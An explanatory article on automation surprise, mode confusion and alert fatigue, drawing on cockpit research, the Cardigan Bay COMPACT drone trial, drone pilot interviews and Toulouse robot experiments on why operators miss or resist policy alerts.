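# Automation surprise and overlooked warnings: why operators miss policy alerts and how the problem is studied

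## Automation surprise, mode confusion and alert fatigue explained

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect. The operator is the person who supervises the system and can intervene. Most early research dealt with airline cockpits, but the problem arises with any machine that acts for long stretches without fresh instructions, including drones, robots and hospital computers. Sometimes the machine has broken down, but sometimes it is following a rule as its designers intended and the operator has missed the message on the display that explains why, or mistaken it for something else.

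In an invented example, an operator sends a drone to photograph a barn two kilometres away. The route crosses a strip of airspace that the authorities closed that morning, so the drone stops at the edge of the strip, 400 metres short of the barn, and hovers. Small grey text in a corner of the operator's tablet reads "GEO LIMIT: HOLD", but the operator is watching the camera picture and does not look there. The operator presses "resume" three times with no effect, then steers the drone home by hand and reports a fault. The engineers who examine the drone find nothing wrong.

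### The basic terms

The closed airspace is a constraint, a rule or limit that the machine must obey even when it blocks the operator's immediate goal. A minimum battery reserve is another. An alert is any signal meant to draw the operator's attention to a condition, including warnings, cautions and alarms. The grey text is a policy alert, which indicates that an action would break a rule the machine enforces, or that such a rule has stopped the action before it finished. Operators who confuse a policy alert with a fault warning will respond incorrectly, because a fault warning requires a repair and a policy alert requires a new plan.

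A mode is a machine setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. While the drone was in its navigation mode, "resume" would have sent it further along the route. At the boundary, the software switched to a hold mode, in which the button does nothing. The operator experienced mode confusion, which means believing that a machine is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstanding what the current mode does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a real case from an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same on it as one of 2.5 degrees, so the pilot has to check a separate mode indication to tell them apart.

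Early automatic systems changed mode only when an operator told them to. The computers that steer a modern airliner along its programmed route also change mode by themselves, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe configuration. The same command can also have different effects depending on when the pilot gives it. Sarter and Woods say this contributed to the 1990 Bangalore crash. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, so the selection also put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew did not discover this until ten seconds before impact.

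Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The drone operator knew that the drone had stopped, but not what that meant or what was likely to happen next.

If the same corner of the tablet had shown forty messages that week, about wind, satellite reception and software updates, and none had mattered, the operator's neglect of it would be a case of alert fatigue. Alert fatigue is a fall in responses to alerts after exposure to many that were false, repeated or irrelevant. A false alarm reports a condition that is absent. A nuisance alert is technically correct but calls for no action, like a fifth reminder of a boundary the operator already knows about. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the result in its 2003 human factors design standard as the "cry-wolf" phenomenon, in which people ignore, mistrust or turn off an alarm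 that is seldom true. Designers cannot solve the problem just by adjusting the alarm's sensitivity, because a system that never misses a danger is likely to give frequent false alarms, especially when the danger is rare.

### Where the ideas came from

The oldest of the main arguments comes from process plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the designer's view that human operators are unreliable and inefficient, so a good system should do without them. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this view. First, designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Second, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have planned any support for them.

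Automation typically leaves operators to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over becomes harder because skills decay without use. A once expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. An operator who must step in suddenly has also had no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Taking over usually demands more skill than normal operation because something unusual has gone wrong.

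Bainbridge cited vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms therefore have to monitor the system, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Adding more alarms helps only up to a point, because many red lights flashing at once confuse people.

A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more variables into account. For the same reason, a person cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its decisions back to where the disagreement starts unless the designers have made it work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow. The stop looked unacceptable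 to the drone operator, and the only reason given for it was in the grey text.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is still a starting point for the field. Its last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge's claim that people who monitor automation need skill, because unskilled people would not know what to look for.

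The vocabulary of surprise came from pilots. In *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, Curry (1985) collected questionnaires from early Boeing 767 crews and grouped some of the answers under "Points of Confusion or Surprise", including an autopilot that turned the "wrong way". In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) then followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. Writers on the subject still repeat questions that come from Wiener's work, such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

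The phrase "automation surprises" was in print by 1993, in a report by Sarter and Woods, whose simulator experiments with airline pilots did much to establish the field. By June 1996, a human factors team at the FAA was also using the word "surprises". *Understanding Autoflight* reproduces the passage, in which the team recalls frequently hearing about automation that behaved in ways crews did not expect. The standard citation for the idea is a later chapter in a human factors handbook, *Automation surprises* by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997).

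According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, the risk is greatest when three conditions occur together: the machine acts without having just been told to, the user has gaps in their mental model of how it works, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The drone meets all three conditions.

Later writers have not clearly separated the terms. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, treat "lack of mode awareness", "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" as names for one class of problem. Separating them is still useful. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief that can last for some time before anything unexpected happens. A surprise is the moment when the machine's behaviour contradicts what the operator expected, and a broken sensor can cause one without any mode confusion.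 Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names two main causes, a poor mental model and poor information about the state of the automation, and argues that no single remedy will address both.

### Two ways to misjudge a machine

A surprised operator has to decide whether the machine is at fault. That judgement can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | Operator believes the machine is acting correctly | Operator believes the machine is acting wrongly |
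|---|---|---|
| **Machine is acting correctly** | Warranted trust: the drone stops at the boundary and the operator plans another route | Unwarranted distrust: the drone stops at the boundary and the operator reports a fault |
| **Machine is acting wrongly** | Unwarranted trust: a position error takes the drone into closed airspace and the operator lets it fly on | Warranted distrust: the operator notices the position error and takes over |

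"Correctly" here means that the machine does what its design and current settings require, based on accurate data. The outcome can still be bad. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) deals in part with automation that "performs as designed" in events that still endanger safety. The rule itself can also be unwise. An operator may reasonably object to where the authorities drew the boundary, but that is a complaint about policy, which an engineer cannot settle by repairing the machine.

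Unwarranted trust in automation is the better-known error. According to the FAA standard, people who trust automation highly may overlook its mistakes, and constant reliability can itself make them less vigilant. Policy alerts exist to prevent the opposite error, unwarranted distrust of correct behaviour. This distrust wastes missions and repair time, and it may lead an operator to override a limit that was protecting somebody. It may also last, because trust falls suddenly after a failure and recovers slowly, according to the standard, and an operator who wrongly believes a failure has occurred probably reacts in much the same way.

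Reducing one error can increase the other. Operators trained to doubt the machine more will catch some real failures, but they will also report more faults in drones that stopped where they should. Operators need a way to tell a real failure from a correct stop, and in the drone's case that depended on the warning.

### The steps a warning must pass

A warning changes what an operator does only if the machine shows it and the operator notices, understands, believes and acts on it.

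Sometimes operators miss a problem because the system never warns them. Woods and Sarter describe autopilots that silently compensate for ice or engine trouble until they near the limit of their control authority, so the crew learns of the problem only when it has to take over. Many systems use alerting by exception, meaning they signal only when something is wrong. Silence can then mean either that all is well or that the monitor has failed. The FAA standard recommends that a system with long uneventful periods give some sign that it is still monitoring.

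Other warnings appear but nobody notices them. The drone operator experienced attentional tunnelling, focusing on one task or display for so long that they missed other important information. Woods and Sarter distinguish the presence of data from observability, the mental work needed to get meaning out of the data. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. Cockpit displays of the 1990s were poor by this standard. Crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, and by then they might have little time to recover.

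An operator who reads "GEO LIMIT: HOLD" may still not understand it, because the phrase could also refer to a lost satellite signal. Pilots told Sarter and Woods of a similar difficulty with the message "Invalid Entry", which appeared when they typed data in the wrong format but didn't help them find the right one. Trippe and Mauro write that pilots must know where to find information, attend to it, interpret it and integrate it with what they know of the system and the intended flight path. For the drone operator, integrating the alert means recognizing that the hold will continue for as long as the route crosses the strip.

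That list omits belief, and policy alerts depend heavily on operators believing them. An operator may understand that the drone is reporting closed airspace but conclude that its map is out of date. This is more likely after past false alarms, or when the message gives no evidence, because the operator then can't check it.

The last step is action, where an operator can accept the warning and still continue because the photograph is urgent or the only alternative offered is to fly by hand. Under the FAA standard, automation should not block a user's action without a means of override, unless there is too little time for the user to decide. An airspace limit fits that advice awkwardly because it is meant to stop even an operator who wants to cross it. A designer who removes the override therefore has more reason to offer an alternative, such as a route around the strip.

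The steps matter because they call for different fixes. Larger text may help an operator who did not notice the message, but it won't help one who thinks the map is wrong. The steps also affect one another. People stop looking at a display they no longer believe, so disbelief can later look like inattention.

### Why "the operator was careless" is a weak explanation

After an incident, the message is easy to find in the log, and the operator's failure to read it looks like negligence. Woods and Sarter describe reviewers who ask how anybody could have missed the critical information. The reviewers already know which information was critical. *Perspectives on Human Error* finds the same pattern in aviation, industry and medicine, where people with a stake in the system blame erratic individuals for undermining equipment that otherwise worked as designed, and the search for causes tends to stop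 there.

Blaming carelessness also doesn't help designers predict which messages people will miss, or when. The remedy it suggests is to tell people to pay attention, but Woods and Sarter report that instructing pilots to look closely at mode indications or call out changes is generally ineffective. They write that human performance plays a part in about 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps, and they treat this as a reason to study what shapes performance.

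Counting pilots' errors leaves out what prompted them, as Trippe and Mauro's evidence shows. They analysed 234 automation surprises that airline crews had reported to a US safety database in 2012, and identified what set off 213 of them. Inappropriate actions by the pilots set off 140 of these, about two thirds. But in 73 of the 140 the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were coping with equipment trouble. Only 28% of the pilots' errors had no outside trigger. The pilots wrote these accounts themselves and may have understated their own fault, but the accounts point to something a regulator could change, the late instructions that make crews reprogram the computer during a busy approach.

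Woods and Sarter reject shifting the blame from the operator to the designer because, they argue, failures have several contributors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient. How much weight to give the individual is still disputed. *Models of Automation surprise*, by De Boer and Dekker, describes two fundamentally different approaches in the literature. One measures a person's thinking against a norm, and the other looks at how people make sense of a situation as it unfolds.

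## The Cardigan Bay drone trial of 2017: correct behaviour rated as failure

In 2017, a military trial in Cardigan Bay, off the west coast of Wales, produced a case similar to the invented barn drone in the previous section. The trial's drone flew under software that limits what the aircraft may do when a rule is at stake. When the software limited the drone, the operator overlooked or ignored the alerts about it and then gave the drone's autonomy poor marks. The trial was very small, and its equipment did not always work, which gave the operator some good reasons for distrust.

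### How COMPACT limits a drone

The software was COMPACT (Configurable Operating Model Policy Automation Control of Tasks), developed by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Its central component, the policy manager, checks a drone's routes and tasks against a set of rules. These cover airspace, the plan for recovering the drone if something goes wrong, and the rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when a force may use its weapons. When an action would break a rule, the policy manager reduces what the drone may do on its own.

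Testing is the main reason to keep the rules in a separate program. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of QinetiQ explain in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (2019) that software that learns may give a different result each time engineers test it, because it can learn from the tests. Software that does not learn can also be impossible to test exhaustively, because even a simple camera-based system for avoiding obstacles quickly generates an almost infinite set of situations to review.

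COMPACT is deterministic, so the same rules and inputs always produce the same result. Engineers can therefore test it thoroughly, and an authority can certify it. Figueiredo and colleagues call it a "policy guard" and argue that if the guard is certified, the more sophisticated software behind it might not need equally rigorous testing. They add that predictable behaviour sometimes matters more than the best possible behaviour. COMPACT's rules vary with the class of airspace, the rules of engagement and the phase of the mission.

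A tester who has the rules and the inputs can predict what COMPACT will do. But an operator in the middle of a mission may not remember which rules apply in the current phase or know that a permission has expired, so a stop the tester could have predicted can look arbitrary to the operator.

In an invented example, a drone is following a small boat that heads east under the next block of airspace, and the drone's route planner proposes to follow it. Before the drone may cross, the controller of that block must have given permission covering the drone's height and the time it will spend there. The current phase of the mission must also allow the drone to follow a boat into that block. Finally, the drone must have a recovery plan that still works from inside that block, with enough battery to get home and a safe route to fly if the radio link fails.

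If all of this holds, the drone crosses, and the operator may never notice that a check took place. If the controller refuses, the drone stays on its own side and the planner has to find another way to keep the boat in view. If the controller doesn't answer, the drone also stays where it is, but the operator should respond differently, because chasing a reply may help and arguing with a refusal probably won't. If the controller agrees on condition that the drone stays below a certain height, the drone crosses but flies lower than the operator asked. If permission runs out while the drone is inside the block, the drone turns back in the middle of a task that was going well.

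Only the first outcome looks like success to the operator. In the others the drone stops, flies at what seems the wrong height or abandons its target, any of which could also be a symptom of a fault. The operator can tell correct behaviour from a fault only if an alert gives the reason.

### What happened in the trial

Three military participants took part in three scenarios, with one assessed run per scenario. They had only a short training beforehand and rated the system themselves on score sheets. The participant who operated the drone rated its autonomy low in the first two runs and mid in the third.

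COMPACT's developers traced the poor ratings to the policy manager. It had constrained the autonomy as designed, but the operator had overlooked or ignored the alerts that reported this. The operator also doubted that the drone was within policy.

That doubt is more specific than the barn operator's belief that the drone had broken down. COMPACT is meant to keep a drone within policy, but the operator watching the drone could not tell whether it was complying. The operator needed positive evidence of compliance, which neither a fault warning nor a better camera picture would have provided.

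"Overlooked or ignored" also does not specify whether the operator failed to notice the alerts, or noticed them and then disbelieved them or judged them unimportant. Ratings on a score sheet cannot show which happened.

Two equipment and communication problems complicate the developers' explanation. In the first run, the command station did not show alerts for policy violations, so inattention cannot fully explain the first low rating. An operator who suspected a violation would have had no way to check, because the station showed no alert whether or not a drone was breaking a rule.

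In the second run, an error in a chat message let the drone enter airspace it had no authority to enter. The operator was right to doubt policy, so this was warranted distrust in the terms of the earlier table. A low rating after such a run is a reasonable judgement of the whole system, even if the policy manager applied its rules correctly to the information it had. Military operators routinely coordinate airspace through such messages, so errors in the messages count as faults of a system that depends on them.

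The two incidents may also have made the operator more likely to ignore later alerts, since people who have seen a monitor miss a violation have less reason to believe it when it does report one. The higher third rating doesn't fit this explanation especially well, but a single score could have risen for many reasons, including the operator's added practice and the different task in the third scenario.

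### How much the ratings can show

The finding about the drone operator rests on three scores, with only one assessed run per scenario. That is too few runs to separate the effect of the policy manager from the effects of the scenario, the order of the runs or the operator's mood. To show that the constraints or the missed alerts caused the low ratings, the developers would also have needed comparison runs without the policy manager or with its alerts in another form.

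It is also unclear what a rating of "autonomy" measures. An operator might give a low mark because the drone performed badly, or because it did little on its own, which would accurately describe a drone whose autonomy the policy manager had just reduced. The short training makes both readings more likely, since an operator with a few hours' experience has had little chance to learn what a normal constraint looks like.

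The developers were judging their own system, and it is convenient for a developer to conclude that the system was right and the operator missed the message. They did, however, report the silent command station and the stray entry into unauthorised airspace, which both count against them. Their account is credible as a description of what went wrong, but it is much weaker as evidence of how often operators misjudge a correct constraint. The robot experiments in Toulouse, in which operators resisted a low-battery return, approach that question under laboratory conditions. A better trial of COMPACT would have recorded separately whether the operator saw, understood and believed each alert, as a later section on testing describes.

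### Why the display was quiet

COMPACT used alerting by exception, so the display showed nothing about policy while the drone kept to the rules. The developers chose this method on military advice.

The advice has a sound basis. An operator's attention is limited, and a stream of messages confirming that all is well is likely to cause alert fatigue. Cockpit designers have long followed the same principle, which they call the "dark" or "quiet" flight deck. If each drone sent a text message once a minute to confirm that it was within policy, an operator in charge of 17 drones would receive more than a thousand messages an hour, almost all of them useless.

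The drawback is that a blank display is ambiguous, as the first run showed. It can mean that there was no alert, or that the operator missed a brief one a minute ago. An operator with a doubt about policy therefore has nothing on the display to check.

As a compromise, the developers proposed a continuous "traffic light" display of policy status. A light takes far less attention than repeated messages because it is silent and needs no reading. An operator who looks up from the camera picture after two minutes can still see the current state, whereas finding an alert that is no longer on screen requires searching a log.

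How much such a light would have helped depends on what it shows. Suppose green means the drone is within policy and red means it is outside it.

| Situation | Alerting by exception | Continuous compliance light |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is within policy and free to carry on | Silence | Green |
| The drone is within policy because the policy manager has stopped it | An alert, which the operator may miss | Green |
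| The drone is outside policy and the monitor detects it | An alert, which the operator may miss | Red |
| The drone is outside policy and the monitor does not detect it | Silence | Green |

The second row is the barn drone's situation. A drone that has stopped at a boundary is complying with its rules, so a compliance light stays green while the operator wonders why the drone isn't moving. The light shows that no rule has been broken, which would have answered the Cardigan Bay operator's doubt, but not that a rule caused the stop. A third colour for "limited by a rule" would be more useful, though the operator would still need a few words to identify the rule and the way around it.

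In the last row, where the policy manager has wrong information about a permission, a green light is worse than silence because it gives false assurance. A light would have caught the entry into unauthorised airspace in the second run only if the software had the correct boundary and permission at that moment. Operators can also stop noticing a continuous display once it has been green for a month. Its advantage over silence is greatest when an operator already has a question, and smaller when the operator does not suspect a problem.

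### A larger trial in 2018

In November 2018 Dstl announced that COMPACT was one of its three contributions to Autonomous Warrior 18, an exercise run by the Royal Australian Navy and Australia's defence science organisation. Scientists from five countries brought together a fleet of air, ground, surface and underwater vehicles at Jervis Bay. Dstl described COMPACT's part as managing policy so that autonomous vehicles could operate safely alongside crewed ones.

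*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes trials on quite a different scale from Cardigan Bay. A single operator managed 17 vehicles, six of them real and the rest simulated, using a command system called AIM that combined 22 components from 14 organisations. In six live trials, an experienced operator used the system while seven experts watched and rated it. In seven further trials, all simulated, the experts operated it themselves for an hour and worked through 35 tasks.

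The results were good on most measures. Mission completion averaged more than 92%, and the operators answered commanders' questions with over 95% accuracy. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. Their workload stayed acceptable, although they dropped some of the less valuable tasks. Six of the seven experts saw "great value" in the concept.

The exercise provides less evidence about policy alerts. Pongracic and colleagues list the number of "COMPACT violations" among their measures but give no figure for it in their results. A count would have shown only how often the rules took effect. To learn whether the Cardigan Bay problem persisted, one would also need to know how many of those events the operators noticed and whether they took them for faults.

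Trust "varied somewhat", which Pongracic and colleagues attribute to the immaturity of the system, the experts' understanding of it, or both. The same two explanations were possible at Cardigan Bay, and neither trial could establish which applied. One expert reported always having good situation awareness and also wrote that people needed more use of the system "to build proficiency and trust". People can feel well informed and still miss an alert, because they are seldom aware of having missed it.

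In July 2019, after both trials, Figueiredo and colleagues still described COMPACT as a research product, neither in service nor fully proven, and made its further development a priority. They also wrote that a certified policy guard would not be enough on its own, because user trust and an understanding of how the system performs require other methods, including some from the behavioural sciences. Certification addresses whether the guard applies its rules correctly, but the Cardigan Bay trial also raised the question of whether the operator can tell that it has.

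### What pilots of larger drones report

Professional drone pilots provide better evidence about everyday operations. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. The pilots had logged between 100 and 1,000 hours on these aircraft, and more than half of the interviews were with crews of the MQ-9A Reaper, a large military drone. Each pilot described one time they had stepped in during automated flight and one time the system had prompted them to.

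On three of the nine occasions when the pilot acted first, the aircraft had developed a fault that the system had not yet reported. Three other pilots were avoiding bad weather, two were correcting something a person had entered wrongly, and one was keeping clear of other aircraft. The events the system flagged were all equipment failures, most often in the sensors that measure airspeed and altitude.

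The three unreported faults show a weakness of alerting by exception even when the monitor works. A warning typically appears when a reading crosses a threshold, so a temperature or pressure can drift towards its limit for some time without one. On some systems, pilots had to remember the limit and compare the reading with it themselves. Often the first clue was that the aircraft did something the pilot didn't expect, such as descending when it should have been level. One pilot recalled distrusting the aircraft at first "because we didn't receive a warning, which was weird."

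For this pilot, the missing alert was enough to damage trust. Grindley and colleagues found the same in other interviews. They counted how often each topic came up together with a loss of trust. Insufficient knowledge of how the automation works came up most often, with 17 mentions, followed by uncertainty about the drone's status or mode with 16 and the absence of information that the pilot thought should have been there with nine. One pilot, asked to imagine being questioned during the event about trusting the aircraft, answered "I'd say no, because I don't know what it's doing". The Cardigan Bay operator had short training and a quiet display, and so had both of the most common problems.

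Pilots also described what helped them trust the system. They referred 14 times to earlier experience of it working or coping with a failure, and several valued displays that confirmed normal operation. One said that the mostly normal indications made it possible to trust the aircraft while dealing with the part that had failed. This gives some support to the traffic light, because a display that is blank when all is well cannot provide this reassurance.

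Grindley and colleagues go further than a light, recommending displays that help pilots see change over time, because a number or a line of text shows only the present value. One pilot described already using such graphs to monitor the airframe. The researchers also want systems to flag old or incorrect data, which would help when a green light has stopped updating. They suggest using sound as well. Pilots who had stood near a drone or flown crewed aircraft spoke of hearing engine changes that a pilot in a remote control station has to find on a screen.

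These proposals come from interviews, and Grindley and colleagues found very little recent research comparing ways of presenting the same information to someone who monitors automation. Studies of more transparent displays commonly report better trust and faster decisions, but also some complacency. Designers therefore still have to rely largely on judgement when choosing between a silent display and a continuous one.

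The interviews also have limits. Pilots were recalling events from memory. The study asked only about interventions that had not ended badly, so it cannot show how often pilots rightly left the machine alone. The number of times pilots mentioned something may not reflect how much it mattered at the time. A second researcher independently coded about a tenth of the material and agreed only moderately with the first.

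More importantly, none of the 18 events arose from a policy alert. The pilots were dealing with weather, traffic, faults and mistaken entries, and in most of these cases it was clearly sensible to intervene. The study supports the idea that missing information leads to distrust, but it offers little direct evidence about pilots whose machine is correctly obeying a rule.

It comes closest in pilots' remarks about the automation's ordinary functions. One pilot was happy to let a protection feature work and saw no need to "completely take control back". Another said that the functions that hold a drone's speed or height can surprise a pilot by doing the opposite of what the pilot asked for, and that when this happens "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing".

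## The Toulouse robot experiments: a low-battery return that operators resisted

In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment in Toulouse in which most participants gave in to the same urge to take control. Their robot was following a battery rule, and they never found out what it was doing. The robot was a real vehicle driving outdoors at ISAE, a French aerospace institute. Each participant wore heart-rate electrodes and an eye tracker, which recorded far more about what people had looked at than the score sheets at Cardigan Bay could.

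### The robot and its battery rule

The 13 participants were French defence staff who had operated robots before. They sat in a closed room with no view of the robot, facing a 24-inch screen. The upper part showed video from the robot's panoramic camera. Around the video, the screen displayed the current stage of the mission, a map, a message panel, a panel for the state of the battery and sensors, and the current mode. In supervised mode, the robot drove itself from one waypoint to the next. Participants could take control by moving the joystick and return control to the robot by releasing it.

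The mission took about four minutes. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for its target, a striped metal panel about a metre long. When the robot came close, the participant received a message to take over and compare the short texts on the two sides of the panel, "OK" on the front and "KO" on the back. The text was legible only within 1.5 metres of the camera, so the participant had to steer carefully using the video.

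During this task an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot's safety procedure sent it back to base by the shortest route. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery" beneath it, the mode label changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice, and the mission strip changed from "Search target" to "Back to base". No sound accompanied the changes.

The experimenters had trained participants for 20 minutes on driving the robot and told them about four possible hazards, including a low battery. They had explained the three on-screen changes that would signal a low battery and told participants to respond by letting the robot return to base immediately. Each participant had then practised detecting and handling every hazard once, and the experimenters had checked that they understood. Unfamiliarity is therefore a weaker explanation here than at Cardigan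 Bay.

### Nine who kept driving

Nine of the 13 participants kept trying to read the target. Whenever they let go of the joystick, the robot began to roll away, and they took back control. They had 50 seconds to discover why this was happening. All nine said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed neither the battery warning nor the other changes. Eye-tracking data support their accounts, since none of them looked at the battery display during that time. The other four participants each looked at it at least once and soon let the robot go.

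| During the battery event | Nine who kept driving | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |
| Average heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats per minute | 3.21 beats per minute |

Some of this contrast resulted from the decision and so cannot explain it. Participants who let the robot go no longer had to steer, so their eyes were free to wander and their heart rates fell. It is fairer to compare the nine persisters before and after the event, because they were driving by hand in both periods. Once the robot began to resist, their heart rates rose further and they looked at fewer parts of the screen, although the steering had not become visually harder. Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused stress, which narrowed attention.

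The four who noticed the battery had looked around the screen more from the start of the mission, and had lower heart rates while searching for and reading the target. They may have had better scanning habits, but four people are too few to test that idea.

In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) analyse the struggle as a problem of authority. The person and the robot could each take over the driving at any moment, and neither could keep control. A designer could end the struggle by guaranteeing the robot control once the battery is low, much as some airliners prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. Dehais and colleagues argue that such an override is meaningless while the operator does not understand what the automation is doing. The participant would be left with a joystick that did nothing, much like the barn drone's operator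 pressing "resume".

### Removing the video for one second

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, used the same robot, mission and battery event to test a different way of announcing the return to base. A control group of 12 people saw only the three original changes. Another 11 people also saw what the researchers call a cognitive countermeasure, which replaces the information a person is fixated on with an explanation.

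The countermeasure started at the same time as the battery event. The video disappeared for one second, and then an explanation replaced it for three seconds. Tessier and Dehais give the wording as "Battery failure, robot returning to base". The video then came back with the explanation over it for another three seconds, after which the screen returned to normal. The robot stood still throughout.

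Eight of the 12 controls kept driving, and they too said they had noticed none of the changes. In the countermeasure group, all 11 noticed the battery problem and understood the robot's behaviour, and ten let it go home. This group watched the video 60.05% of the time, compared with 91.13% for the controls, and looked at an average of 7.81 screen areas, compared with 4.66. Their heart rates were 1.55 beats per minute above resting level, compared with 11.48 for the controls.

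Only one participant in the countermeasure group persisted, driving on for 50 seconds until the experiment ended. This person knew the battery was low but believed enough power remained to finish the job. The alert was noticeable and clear, but the participant disagreed with the rule. Repeating the message more forcefully would probably have achieved little. An estimate of the minutes of power left might have helped more, because it would have shown either that the participant was wrong or that the rule was too cautious. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment that Dehais and colleagues cite, two of 13 pilots who received a countermeasure also continued a landing they knew was dangerous.

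Tessier and Dehais give slightly different numbers for what appears to be the same robot experiment. They report that nine of the 11 gave control back immediately and two thought they had time to continue. With either count, a log that recorded only whether the operator obeyed would not distinguish participants who saw the warning and continued from those who never saw it.

The two experiments may also not be fully independent. Dehais and colleagues write that they randomly assigned participants to the two groups. But Tessier and Dehais describe one experiment with 13 people and a second with 11, with no further control group, which suggests that the 12 controls came from the original 13. The published averages fit this reading. If one persister who looked at three screen areas is left out of the 13, the remaining 12 average 4.67 areas, almost exactly the figure for the controls. If the groups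 did overlap, the eight persisters in the control group are mostly the same people as the earlier nine, so they do not confirm the earlier result. The gap between the control and countermeasure groups would still be large, though the small numbers leave its exact size uncertain.

### Tunnelling, perseveration and simpler explanations

The Toulouse researchers attribute the nine operators' persistence to two mechanisms that reinforce each other. Attentional tunnelling narrows where people look and listen, and perseveration is continuing with an activity after the reason for it has gone. Tessier and Dehais propose that an unexpected change of plan puts the operator in conflict with the machine, and the effort to win that conflict narrows the operator's attention. The operator then misses the information that would explain the change, so the machine's next action is also unexpected. Commitment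 worsens the problem because people find a goal harder to drop the longer and more strongly they have pursued it.

A simpler explanation is that the warnings were in the wrong place. Participants had to watch the video to steer, and all three changes appeared outside it. The mode label flashed only twice, and "Back to base" appeared in green, which people seldom associate with trouble. Even someone driving calmly and well could have missed all three. The experiment cannot rule this out, because no group saw the same changes without a conflict, and no group had a conflict with the warning inside the video. Still, the robot repeatedly drove off, which was a good reason to check the rest of the screen, and none of the nine checked the battery in 50 seconds. Poor placement explains why they missed the changes at first better than why they kept missing them.

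The timing may also have mattered. The battery event came when the target was almost legible, and a sensible operator might have seen the warning and decided to take ten more seconds. Operators who did this against a clear instruction might later have preferred to say that they had noticed nothing. The eye-tracking data make it unlikely that this explains all nine cases. However, being close to the goal could have made operators less willing to look away from the video. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of conflict, and they tested it at only one point in the mission. Triggering the same event while the robot was still far from the target would help separate the effect of being close to the goal from the effect of the conflict.

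Moving the warning into the video would probably help, but operators could still miss it through inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, about half of viewers busy with a counting task fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The robot's operators had a simpler problem, since they never looked at the battery icon. But *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) cites several experiments in which people missed conspicuous, unexpected events even at the centre of their gaze.

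### Which part of the countermeasure worked

The countermeasure removed the picture, put the explanation where the participant was already looking, stopped the robot and improved the wording. The original display had shown the cause beside the battery icon, the change of control on the mode label and the new plan on the mission strip, whereas the new message gave the cause and the plan in one sentence. Stopping the robot may have been just as important, because it paused the struggle for control and gave the participant seven seconds with nothing to steer. No group received the message without losing the picture, or had the robot stop without receiving the message, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

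The participants' first eye movements are the best evidence that blanking the video had an effect of its own. In the one second before the explanation appeared, nine of the 11 looked away from where the video had been. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission strip and one at the map, so most had started searching in useful places before they read the explanation.

Their training may have led them to check the battery. The experimenters had taught them that a frozen screen meant they had lost communication with the robot, and that they should then check the battery level before deciding whether to abandon the mission. A video that suddenly goes blank looks much like a communication fault. Operators without this training might just wait for the picture to return.

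Dehais and colleagues recommend the countermeasure only as a last option, when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk, but the experiment tested it in easier conditions. Every participant in the group received it as soon as the battery event began, before any struggle could develop. Using it as a last option would require software to detect that an operator was in trouble, and a false detection would blank a display that someone was using properly. A ground robot can wait for seven seconds, but even that short a removal can be dangerous in an aircraft about to land.

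*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* reports that two intrusive alert designs impaired controllers' main task, while a simpler animated box drew their attention without doing so. Saint-Lot and colleagues add that removing information made people quicker to leave their main task for an alarm but slower to resume it.

They therefore tried a milder version, an orange-red tint that covered the whole screen for 300 milliseconds but left everything visible. Twenty-two experienced controllers each worked through two busy simulated scenarios, one with the tint and one without. Six alerts in each scenario warned that aircraft were too close together. The controllers detected 57.9% of the alerts without the tint and 69.4% with it, and their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds. Their performance on the main task did not change measurably.

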